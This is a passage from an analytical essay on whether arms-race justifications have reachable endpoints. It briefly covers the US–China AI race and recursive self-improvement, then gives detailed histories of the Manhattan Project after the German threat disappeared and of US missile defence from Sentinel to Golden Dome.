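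Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion, arguing that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up can help a follower narrow the gap. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. An American lead in chips may therefore last longer than a lead in models. Even so, Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.

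Defenders can reply that a decisive strategic advantage would end the race. The best argument for this is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a short lead in time into an enormous lead in power. If each side's AI doubles in capability every four months and China is a year behind, American systems are eight times as capable as Chinese ones. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month for both sides, the same one-year gap would make American systems about 4,000 times as capable.

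Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would work this way, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and AI needs hardware and electricity. If capability grew by a fixed amount each year, a country one year behind would have half the leader's capability in the second year and about 91 percent in the eleventh. Nobody yet knows which view is closer to the truth, so neither defenders nor critics can be sure whether the race has this finish line.

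Even the enormous lead would not end the race unless the leader used it. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so an AI attack might not disable them. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A defender could answer that the leader would instead use its advantage to negotiate a settlement. A settlement would end the race, but the defender would then have to explain why, after losing, China would accept terms that it would refuse now.

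Amodei can't easily appeal to this endpoint, because he wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, partly through a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. That is sensible given the danger, but it rules out the most plausible way to gain a lead that nobody could overtake. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes democracies with "a commanding lead" over China and urges policymakers to lock it in. A lead that depends on export controls would last only as long as the controls worked, so the contest would not end in 2028.

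### Why a reachable end matters

A justification can hold for a long time and still have an end. When Britain was fighting alone in 1940, nobody knew how long the danger would last, but people could say what would end it, such as new allies or a German defeat. The case for racing also has an end if its defenders would stop once China fell far behind or accepted limits that others could check. But a goal of always staying ahead has no end, because success gives the leader more to protect.

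Defenders might reply that countries keep armies and police forces forever without anyone demanding an end date. That is true, but keeping a police force doesn't add a new chance of catastrophe every year. In the earlier example of endless small steps, each generation of AI carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so the total would pass the illustrative limit of 5.3 percentage points at the sixth generation.

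An endless programme could still be justified if the danger fell quickly enough. If the chance of catastrophe started at 1 percent and halved with each generation of AI, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent. This is roughly what Amodei hopes pacing will achieve. A defender who can't say what would end the race therefore needs evidence that each generation is much safer than the last. Amodei's rule about the lead makes that harder, because it would have companies speed up when China drew close, whether or not the danger had fallen.

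## The atomic bomb after the German threat disappeared

The physicists who urged the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. That fear lost its basis in late 1944, when American investigators found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, continued anyway. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. American leaders then built a large arsenal against the Soviet Union, their wartime ally.

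Whether this change of purpose was legitimate depends partly on who gave which reason, and when. Several participants told their stories only decades later, and their memories don't always match the documents.

### The race with Germany, 1939 to 1943

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". The American government paid for small-scale research at first and moved to full production in mid-1942, when fear of a German bomb was greatest. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence reports to support this. German physicists did understand the possibilities,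 but at about that time the German authorities were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort.

By the time the German threat disappeared, officials had already written down another reason to build the bomb. In a March 1942 memo, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that using atomic bombs successfully "might be determining in the war effort" and warned that it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy succeeded first. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes the memo and argues that fear of Germany gave the project its urgency. That is probably right, but Bush already saw the bomb as a way to win the war as well as a protection against Germany.

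On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group of officials overseeing the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his summary that most members favoured a concentration of Japanese ships at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. They reasoned that a bomb that failed to explode there would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. The scientists did not know about this discussion. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was amazed to learn of it.

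Makhijani (2025) dates the end of Germany as a target to this meeting, which reads a great deal into one item on a long agenda, two years before any bomb was ready. The committee's reason for preferring Japan also assumed that Germany had a programme that could benefit from a dud. In August 1943 the committee reported that, if the war dragged on, Germany might get the bomb first and the Allies might have to endure "the first punishing blows".

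In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. He noted afterwards that he didn't think he had got the point across.

Later in 1943 the project chose the American B-29 bomber to carry the weapon. The official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the programme after the war, treats this as a sign that Japan was already the target, since nobody intended the B-29 for Europe. Another explanation is that the only alternative was the British Lancaster, and the head of the American air forces insisted on an American aircraft.

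### The threat fades, 1944

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme would not produce a bomb, and it told the Americans so. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed*, goes further, charging that Churchill's government had good evidence from mid-1942 and kept it from the Americans for well over a year. If so, the British share the blame for the haste of 1942 and 1943, but not for Groves's decision in 1944 not to rely on the assessment they had given him.

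Groves's caution was reasonable at first, because it is hard to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. But requiring near certainty meant that the German threat could justify the project almost until Germany surrendered.

Other leaders were already talking about the race in the past tense. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the United States had been in a serious race early in the effort.

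Between those two briefings, Groves reportedly gave a very different reason for the project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a Los Alamos dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admits that he is paraphrasing. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says Groves called this "one purpose" of the project. The difference matters because a general can expect a weapon to be useful against a future rival without building it for that reason.

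No record from 1944 confirms the remark, but Groves's appointment book shows that he visited Los Alamos twice that March. The nuclear historian Stan Norris checked the book and reported the visits in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. The remark also fits Groves's later claim that he had believed since 1942 that "Russia was our enemy" and had run the project on that basis. But he made that claim in hindsight too, and his letter of January 1944 shows him still taking the German danger seriously.

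In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that, when a bomb was ready, "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They didn't mention Germany as a target. They also rejected a proposal by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to lay the groundwork for international control by sharing information with other nations, including the Soviet Union.

The decisive evidence about Germany came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 the team entered Strasbourg with American troops and, according to HistoryNet, found a large collection of German physicists' papers. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

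Norris thinks the finding convinced Groves by about the beginning of December, though other evidence suggests that Groves kept some doubts until the Allies seized the German scientists and materials in the spring. Norris also says that Groves tried to restrict the news so that his own scientists would keep working. If he did, he must have thought that some of them still needed the German threat as a reason to continue.

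Germany may still have been a possible target at the end of 1944. Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop* reports Groves's later claim that at a meeting on 30 December, during the German counter-offensive in the Ardennes, Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to use the bomb on Germany. Groves had a motive to say this, because critics were alleging that the United States had spared Germany on racial grounds. Neither Stimson's diary nor Groves's own memorandum of the meeting mentions the exchange. It may still have happened, and if it did, Roosevelt no longer saw the bomb only as a deterrent.

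### From Germany's defeat to Hiroshima and the Cold War

On 27 March 1945, as Germany was collapsing, Groves met the undersecretary of war, who asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Groves's record, quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), they agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead". Groves also said that flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

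On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson: "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." Japan was plainly the target by then. The claim that it always had been fits the minutes of May 1943, but leaves out the years in which fear of Germany had driven the work. It would also have surprised most of the scientists, who, as far as Bethe and his colleague Glenn Seaborg remembered, expected Germany to be the first target until it surrendered.

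Two days later Stimson briefed Harry Truman, who had become president after Roosevelt's death on 12 April. Stimson gave him a larger reason, that if nations could work out how to use the weapon properly, they might save "the peace of the world and our civilization". Germany surrendered on 8 May, and no scientist is known to have left the project because of it. Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos, said in 1981 that he had "immorally" failed to reconsider his work then, and that he hadn't thought about it.

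*The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, summarises the historian Alex Wellerstein's argument that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. This contradicts the familiar account of Hiroshima, in which Truman compared the bomb with an invasion of Japan and chose the lesser evil. Byers reports an older view, that Truman decided on 1 June after talking to James Byrnes, soon to be his secretary of state. If Wellerstein is right, the best-known lesser-evil argument for a weapon was not the reason it was used.

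The bombs fell on 6 and 9 August. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves asked the United States after the war to keep making them, at an estimated $500 million a year, until there was a workable international policy. No other country had a bomb to deter then. Stalin had a small programme before Hiroshima and turned it into an all-out effort afterwards, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1960, Makhijani writes, the American arsenal held more than 18,000 warheads. The Soviet threat was real, but the American programme had helped to speed up its development.

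### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realized early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and spent months deciding whether to work on it. That August he visited his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said he would not do such work himself but told Rotblat to follow his own conscience. War broke out two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool. When Germany overran Poland, he put his scruples aside and took a proposal to James Chadwick, who headed the laboratory.

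He had persuaded himself that Germany could be stopped from using a bomb only if its enemies had one too and threatened to retaliate. In a passage reproduced in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005), he says he never envisaged using the bomb, even against the Germans. This made his justification unusually easy to end, because without a German bomb there would be nothing to deter.

Soon after reaching Los Alamos in early 1944, Rotblat began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb. The Americans needed enormous resources to make one, and he didn't believe that Germany could match them while fighting for survival. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed. According to Rotblat's 1989 account, Chadwick told him in October 1944 that intelligence now showed the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he decided to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

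Security officers had a thick file portraying Rotblat as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the details were false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say it was because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

Rotblat later listed his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all three groups together were a minority with a social conscience, and that most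 scientists were content to leave the decision to others. Of these reasons, only saving lives could justify continuing, and curiosity would have kept people at work whatever Germany was doing.

Wellerstein thinks the familiar story of Rotblat's departure is too neat. He draws on the biographer Andrew Brown, who emphasises Rotblat's family in occupied Poland and his refusal to become a British citizen. Brown argues that Rotblat was pushed out. French scientists attached to the project wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. This caused a row between Washington and London, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team. Brown adds that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on the British bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) had warned that he was leaving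 out personal elements that were not unimportant.

The dates partly support Rotblat's account. Wellerstein notes that the French problem surfaced in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave within days of hearing Chadwick's news in October, that problem may explain why Chadwick let him go but not why he asked. But the October date rests on Rotblat's memory 45 years later, and it surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, because it came before the Alsos findings. Rotblat also remembered reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, although Groves's appointment book puts him in Washington on 25 February, before he had arrived at Los Alamos. Still, British intelligence had doubted the German programme for a year by October 1944, so Chadwick could easily have heard something then.

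Norris seems right to suggest that Rotblat left more because of the news about Germany than because of Groves's remark, since he stayed for some eight months after hearing the remark at dinner. His wife, his nationality and the diplomatic row probably made leaving easier, but none of them shows that his stated reason was false.

### Trying to reopen the question from inside

The most organised challenge came from Chicago, where scientists had solved their main problems by 1944 and had time to think about what would follow, while those at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the bomb. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb's effect on the years after the war mattered more than its use in the war. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the president died before opening the letter.

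Szilard was sent to Byrnes instead. He later recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe. This is also a recollection, but Szilard heard the argument himself.

On 11 June a committee of seven Chicago scientists under James Franck completed the Franck Report. It argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would cost the United States support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement to control nuclear weapons less likely. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a note that, in Byers' reading, was meant to blunt its effect. On 16 June a panel of leading scientists, including Compton and Los Alamos's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

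The report had little chance of changing anything, because the committee advising Stimson had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

In July Szilard circulated a petition because he wanted many scientists to record their moral opposition to using the bomb at that stage of the war. Seventy people in Chicago endorsed it, according to ZNetwork's *80 Years After Trinity*. Szilard also tried to circulate it at Los Alamos, by then the centre of the project, but the plan to bomb Japan did not change.

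These efforts were mostly about how to use the bomb. Chicago scientists did discuss forgoing even a test, but the Franck Report took the weapon's existence for granted. The time to ask whether to finish the bomb was around December 1944, when few scientists knew that the German threat had gone. Groves compartmentalized information, the army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and Rotblat, who did know, couldn't explain himself to anyone.

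### Momentum, Japan and the Soviet Union

Makhijani argues that by late 1944 the project had too much momentum to stop, whatever Germany was doing, because the officials who had spent so much had to show a result. There is good evidence that they worried about this. In March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official had joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would investigate nothing, and that if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else.

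The other explanation is that the project no longer needed the German threat to justify it. Planners had set an invasion of Japan for 1 November 1945 and expected massive loss of life. Groves testified in 1954 that Stimson had told him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could. On this account, the officials' reason stayed the same, and Germany's defeat removed the reason only for the scientists who had joined because of Germany.

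The speed of the work in 1945 doesn't show what motivated it. Makhijani says the project accelerated after December 1944, while Groves denied that the urgency had increased and said it had been there from the start. Groves did speed up plutonium production; otherwise there would not have been enough for a test until mid-October. Someone trying to save lives would have hurried because people were dying every day, but so would someone trying to justify the expense, because Japan might surrender before the bomb was ready.

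I think the second explanation better explains why officials wanted to continue, while momentum better explains why they never seriously reviewed the decision. Bush's memo of March 1942 and the agreement of September 1944 both predate the Alsos findings, so officials did not invent the idea of using the bomb against Japan as a replacement for the German threat. But Groves's record of agreeing with the undersecretary that going ahead was still necessary does not compare the bomb with other ways to end the war.

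There were alternatives to the bomb. American commanders called back from Germany in June 1945 thought that blockade and conventional bombing could force a surrender without an invasion. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, without the atomic bombs or Soviet entry into the war. The survey had the benefit of hindsight, and blockade and conventional bombing would also have killed many civilians. But ending the war was a sufficient reason to use the bomb only if these alternatives were worse.

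Bohr foresaw the arms race as clearly as anyone in 1944, and he concluded that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. So a leader who expected Soviet rivalry early on still had to argue that an American monopoly would be safer than openness to justify continuing in secret. Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's proposal, and Roosevelt sided with him.

### The tests for pretext

The four tests used earlier for the bombing of German cities give different answers for the two reasons that replaced the German threat.

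| Test | Ending the war with Japan | Deterring or pressing the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone state it before the German threat ended? | Yes, in wartime documents | Probably, but the evidence is mostly later recollection |
| Did the programme change to fit it? | Partly | Yes, but mainly after 1945 |
| Would it have justified starting from nothing? | Not in late 1944 | Perhaps, as a deterrent |
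| Did people who gained nothing accept it? | Hard to tell | Disputed |

The case for Japan is strongest on timing. The programme also adapted to that purpose, as the air force trained and equipped a special group to drop the bombs in the Pacific. But the factories and bomb designs did not change, which is unsurprising because one bomb could serve several purposes.

Nobody would have started a bomb programme from nothing in December 1944 to defeat Japan, because the existing one had begun full production in mid-1942 and still needed about seven more months to yield a bomb. The exception for programmes that can finish with little further harm doesn't apply, because much of the harm was still to come. The bombs had not yet killed anyone, and the large plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, began chemical separation only on 26 December.

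The Soviet case does better on this test than one might expect. Rotblat had wanted a bomb in 1939 because a hostile dictatorship might build one, and by 1949 another hostile dictatorship, the Soviet Union, had done so. But the Soviet programme was small in early 1945, and the American bomb turned it into an all-out effort. A defender of the Soviet case would have to show that Stalin would have built a bomb even if the Americans had not, which is plausible but impossible to check.

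The last test doesn't work well here because the project was secret. Most of the reasons came from officials whose reputations depended on its success, and hardly anyone without a stake knew enough to judge those reasons. The Franck group came closest to being independent. It accepted the goal of peace but rejected a surprise attack.

Ending the war with Japan was probably a sincere reason for continuing the bomb project, though nobody examined it as carefully as its consequences warranted. Gaining leverage over the Soviet Union was a sincere reason for some officials, such as Byrnes in 1945, but it is unclear how much it drove the work before Germany's defeat. Roosevelt left too little on paper to show what he intended.

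The German threat may have become a pretext during 1944, at least as a reason given to the scientists. Senior officials increasingly had Japan in mind, while many of the scientists kept working because of Germany. If Norris is right that Groves withheld the Alsos findings to keep them at work, Groves was relying on a reason he no longer believed. Makhijani asks how many would have left if they had known. No one can say, because the one scientist known to have left for that reason wasn't allowed to tell the others.

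## Nuclear forces and missile defence after the Soviet Union

American officials have changed the stated enemy of missile defence several times since 1967. Unlike the change of enemy during the atomic bomb project, which came in the middle of a war, these changes came in peacetime, and officials usually published the threat, the design and the cost. A missile defence is designed to find incoming missiles and destroy them in flight. It is less dangerous than a bomb, and its main risk is a faster arms race, because a rival may build more missiles to get past it.

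### Sentinel, aimed at China

In September 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a "thin" anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to protect the United States from China. In its annual report for fiscal 1968, the Department of Defense (1971) described the system, called Sentinel, as 15 to 20 batteries with two kinds of interceptor. Spartan would destroy missiles above the atmosphere, several hundred miles away, and Sprint would intercept others at 15 to 25 miles. The Army expected to finish in five or six years for more than $5 billion, roughly $50 billion in today's money.

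China had no intercontinental missiles in 1967 and deployed its first in about 1981. McNamara said it would be "insane and suicidal" for China to attack, as Wilson reported in *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*. McNamara's earlier *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed the events that made a decision urgent. The first two were the Soviet Union's faster build-up of intercontinental missiles and its new ABM system around Moscow, followed by events in China.

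At a January 1967 meeting with the president, one adviser saw no need for a defence against China but thought a thin system could help against an accidental launch or a troublesome new nuclear power. He thought it could also partly protect Minuteman, the American land-based missile force (*POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, 1967). In August, Rostow repeated in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) that the China-oriented system would also protect Minuteman against a Soviet attack. So officials had identified most of the later reasons for missile defence before they built anything.

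Naming China was politically convenient. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a larger defence, but McNamara argued in the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) that a heavy system would lead the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to offset it. A small system gave the Chiefs a start on the defence they wanted and left room for talks with Moscow. McNamara also foresaw pressure to expand it into a "heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system", as quoted in *The Wrong Race* (1967).

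The choice of sites suggests that some planners were already thinking of expanding the system. The Army wanted to put Chicago's Spartan battery in Libertyville, about 25 miles from the city limits. In January 1969 a member of Congress complained, in *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, that an Army expert had admitted a site about 125 miles north would protect Chicago equally well against China. A suburban site makes more sense if the Army hoped to add short-range Sprint missiles later, though the Army may also have had practical reasons for choosing it.

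Two months later President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard, moved its planned sites to the Minuteman fields and gave Soviet missiles as a main reason. The 1972 ABM Treaty then limited each side to two sites, later reduced to one. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it almost as soon as it was working. Safeguard ended even though the Soviet missile threat was growing, because its 100 interceptors could do little against that threat.

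### From a Soviet attack to a limited one

Ronald Reagan revived the idea on a much larger scale in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). About 80 percent of his speech concerned rearming against the Soviet threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). His administration planned to spend about $26 billion on research over five years. By 1991, the first large deployment might have 4,000 interceptors in space and 2,000 on the ground to deter attacks by 1,000 or more warheads, according to Hall and Mosher's *The Budgetary Impact of Limiting Strategic Defense Initiative Programs* (1992), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) memorandum.

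In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave priority to a smaller system, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS). It would stop up to 200 warheads with 1,000 interceptors in space and 750 on the ground. Hall and Mosher attribute the change to events in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, while the history *Ballistic Missile Defense* also cites the Scud missiles Iraq launched in the Gulf War. Both explanations fit the date, since Bush spoke while Iraq was firing Scuds and eleven months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

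The missile defence budget didn't shrink as the threat did. The administration expected GPALS to cost about $63 billion from 1993 to 2005, in 1992 dollars. It also kept the larger deployment as a possible next step and wanted money for successor weapons, which brought the total to about $88 billion. Congress provided $4.2 billion for 1992, the most SDI had ever received. Several parts of GPALS were older SDI designs with new names.

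The United States had some reason to prepare for smaller attackers. A Pentagon briefing, cited in the Heritage Foundation's *For Strategic Defense*, projected that 24 Third World countries would have ballistic missiles by 2000. But that figure included missiles of any range, and most could not reach the United States. An attacker with few ballistic missiles might also use aircraft or cruise missiles. *Defense Against Nuclear Weapons*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Pentagon's request for air defence research was only 6 percent as large as its request for SDI. If smaller attackers had determined the whole design, the two requests would probably have been closer in size.

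Hall and Mosher also priced a cheaper plan, under which the government would deploy only short-range defences for troops and allies and spend $1.2 billion a year on research into strategic defence. It would have cost about $28 billion through 2005, compared with $88 billion. They pointed out that American planners would know how the threat had changed long before any defence was ready. I think this is a good argument against hurrying, although a supporter of GPALS could reply that research alone would leave the country exposed for years if the threat returned.

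### Rogue states and the end of the ABM Treaty

American officials used "rogue state" for small, hostile governments that sought long-range missiles or weapons of mass destruction. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as "backlash states". Supporters of missile defence argued that the leaders of such states might be harder to deter than Soviet leaders had been, or might use a few missiles to keep the United States out of a regional war. They also argued that these states' arsenals, unlike the Soviet arsenal, would be small enough to stop.

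The first part is disputable, because firing one missile at the United States would be as suicidal for North Korea as McNamara thought it would be for China. The worry about regional wars is harder to dismiss, since a president might hesitate to defend South Korea if that put Los Angeles at risk.

In 1993 the Clinton administration cut planned five-year spending on missile defence from $39 billion to $18 billion and gave priority to defending troops and allies. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to build a suitable missile. North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan the next month. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a defence against limited attack as soon as technology allowed.

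Clinton's design began with 100 ground-based interceptors in Alaska, which the CBO expected to cost nearly $30 billion through 2015. He left the decision whether to build it to his successor, George W. Bush, who announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California (NY1, 2025).

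North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, so the threat was real but came later than many people in 1998 had feared. The category of "rogue states" was a weak guide to when the missile defence programme should end, because another state could always be added to it. By the end of 2003 the United States had overthrown Iraq's government and Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programmes, yet deployment began the following year. North Korea was still a sufficient reason to continue.

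### China and Russia return

In January 2025, *Executive Order 14186* (Trump, 2025) called for a shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It named no current adversary, but "peer" and "near-peer" plainly meant Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, head of the programme, now called Golden Dome, later named both countries, along with North Korea and Iran, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 1news.az in *«Золотой купол» США может обойтись в $1 трлн*.

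Trump wrote that Reagan's programme had been cancelled before it could reach its goal, but the official history, Kaplan's *Missile Defense* (2008), describes a continuous organisation that changed its name in 1994 and 2002. He also wrote that the threat had grown more intense over 40 years. New delivery systems support that claim, but Russia has about 4,300 warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

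The American missile defence programme may have helped create part of the new threat. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Russia had other reasons to modernise its weapons, so his account may be partly a pretext. But Hall and Mosher report that Soviet officials gave a similar warning in 1991, saying that American defences would force Moscow to leave a new arms reduction treaty so that it could deploy more missiles.

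Golden Dome's first stage is much narrower than the system Trump ordered. It is due by 2028 and will connect existing systems to defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is still in development. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The CBO estimated that a system meeting the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that the CBO based this estimate on a hypothetical design because most details of the real one are secret.

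| Plan | Stated threat | Design | Official cost, in dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 1967 | China; accidental launch | 15 to 20 batteries | over $5 billion |
| SDI's first large deployment, as planned in 1991 | Soviet attack with 1,000 or more warheads | about 4,000 interceptors in space and 2,000 on the ground | over $20 billion beyond GPALS |
| GPALS, 1991 | Limited attack with up to 200 warheads | 1,000 in space and 750 on the ground | $63 billion, 1993 to 2005 |
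| National missile defence, 2000 | Rogue states | 100 on the ground at first | nearly $30 billion to 2015 |
| After the treaty, 2002 | Rogue states; accidental launch | 44 on the ground by 2017 | $8.3 billion requested for all missile defence in fiscal 2002 |
| Golden Dome, 2025 | Peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries | space and ground systems, mostly secret | $185 billion to 2035 |

### How force planners chose adversaries

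The rest of the American military faced the same problem in the early 1990s. In 1991 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was "running out of demons" and was down to Castro and Kim Il Sung. The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 required the military to be able to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time, and used an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea as its examples. Critics thought the planners had started from the forces they wanted and found wars to match. But the review cut the Army to 10 active divisions, from 18 in 1990, so it didn't preserve the old force, even if that was the aim.

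The main threats in US nuclear planning changed several times after the Soviet Union collapsed. The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study of nuclear policy and forces, cut deployed weapons but kept others in reserve in case reform failed in Russia. The next review, which leaked in 2002, discussed contingencies involving North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya as well as China. The 2010 review put nuclear terrorism and proliferation first. The 2018 review returned the emphasis to competition with Russia and China, which the Pentagon used to justify two new lower-yield nuclear options. The 2022 review warned that by the 2030s the United States would face two major nuclear powers at once for the first time.

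The Pentagon is now conducting a less formal strategy review. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants more credible options for regional nuclear war and would put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as much of an enemy's nuclear force as possible. The association argues that without this requirement there would be no plausible reason to enlarge the American arsenal whenever China's or Russia's grows. Whether a new threat justifies more weapons therefore depends on what the weapons are for, and planners can change that without learning anything new about the enemy.

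### What shrank when the threat did

The United States cut its nuclear stockpile in the 1990s, which it would have had little reason to do if officials had simply replaced the Soviet Union with new enemies. According to declassified government figures, the stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994 and 5,113 in 2009. The Federation of American Scientists estimated it at about 3,700 in February 2026, as reported in Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian summary of American reporting. That is about a sixth of the 1989 figure.

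Defence spending fell by roughly a third in real terms between its peak in the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Active-duty forces shrank from about 2.1 million people in 1990 to 1.4 million in 2000. President George H. W. Bush withdrew nearly all tactical nuclear weapons based abroad or at sea, cancelled a small mobile missile and a new air-launched one, and limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft instead of the 75 then planned. He cut the missile and bomber programmes even though contractors, military sponsors and members of Congress supported them.

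South Africa went further and gave up its whole arsenal. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. He said the bombs had been a response to Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the build-up of Cuban troops in Angola. By the time he ordered the dismantling, around the start of 1990, Cuba had agreed to withdraw, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending.

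The order of events fits his explanation, but it would also fit if the government wanted to end South Africa's isolation or to keep a future African National Congress government from inheriting the bombs. All three motives could have operated together, and the dates don't help separate them because the threat and white rule were ending at the same time. The case still shows that a government can consider the end of a threat a good enough reason to give publicly for disarming. It shows less about large programmes, because South Africa's was small and secret and had no big industry lobbying to keep it.

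### Four explanations for changing reasons

Scholars and critics of defence policy offer several explanations for why a programme's reasons change. Each leads one to expect different evidence.

According to the bureaucratic account, an organisation that loses its mission looks for a new one, because its budget and its staff's careers depend on having one. Michael Klare argued in 1995 that Pentagon leaders had promoted the rogue-state threat to preserve large forces after the Cold War. If he is right, the new reasons should come mainly from inside the organisation, and spending should hold up even as the threat shrinks. GPALS fits this well, because it kept old components and received record funding. The 1993 halving of the missile defence plan and the cuts in warheads and troops fit much less well.

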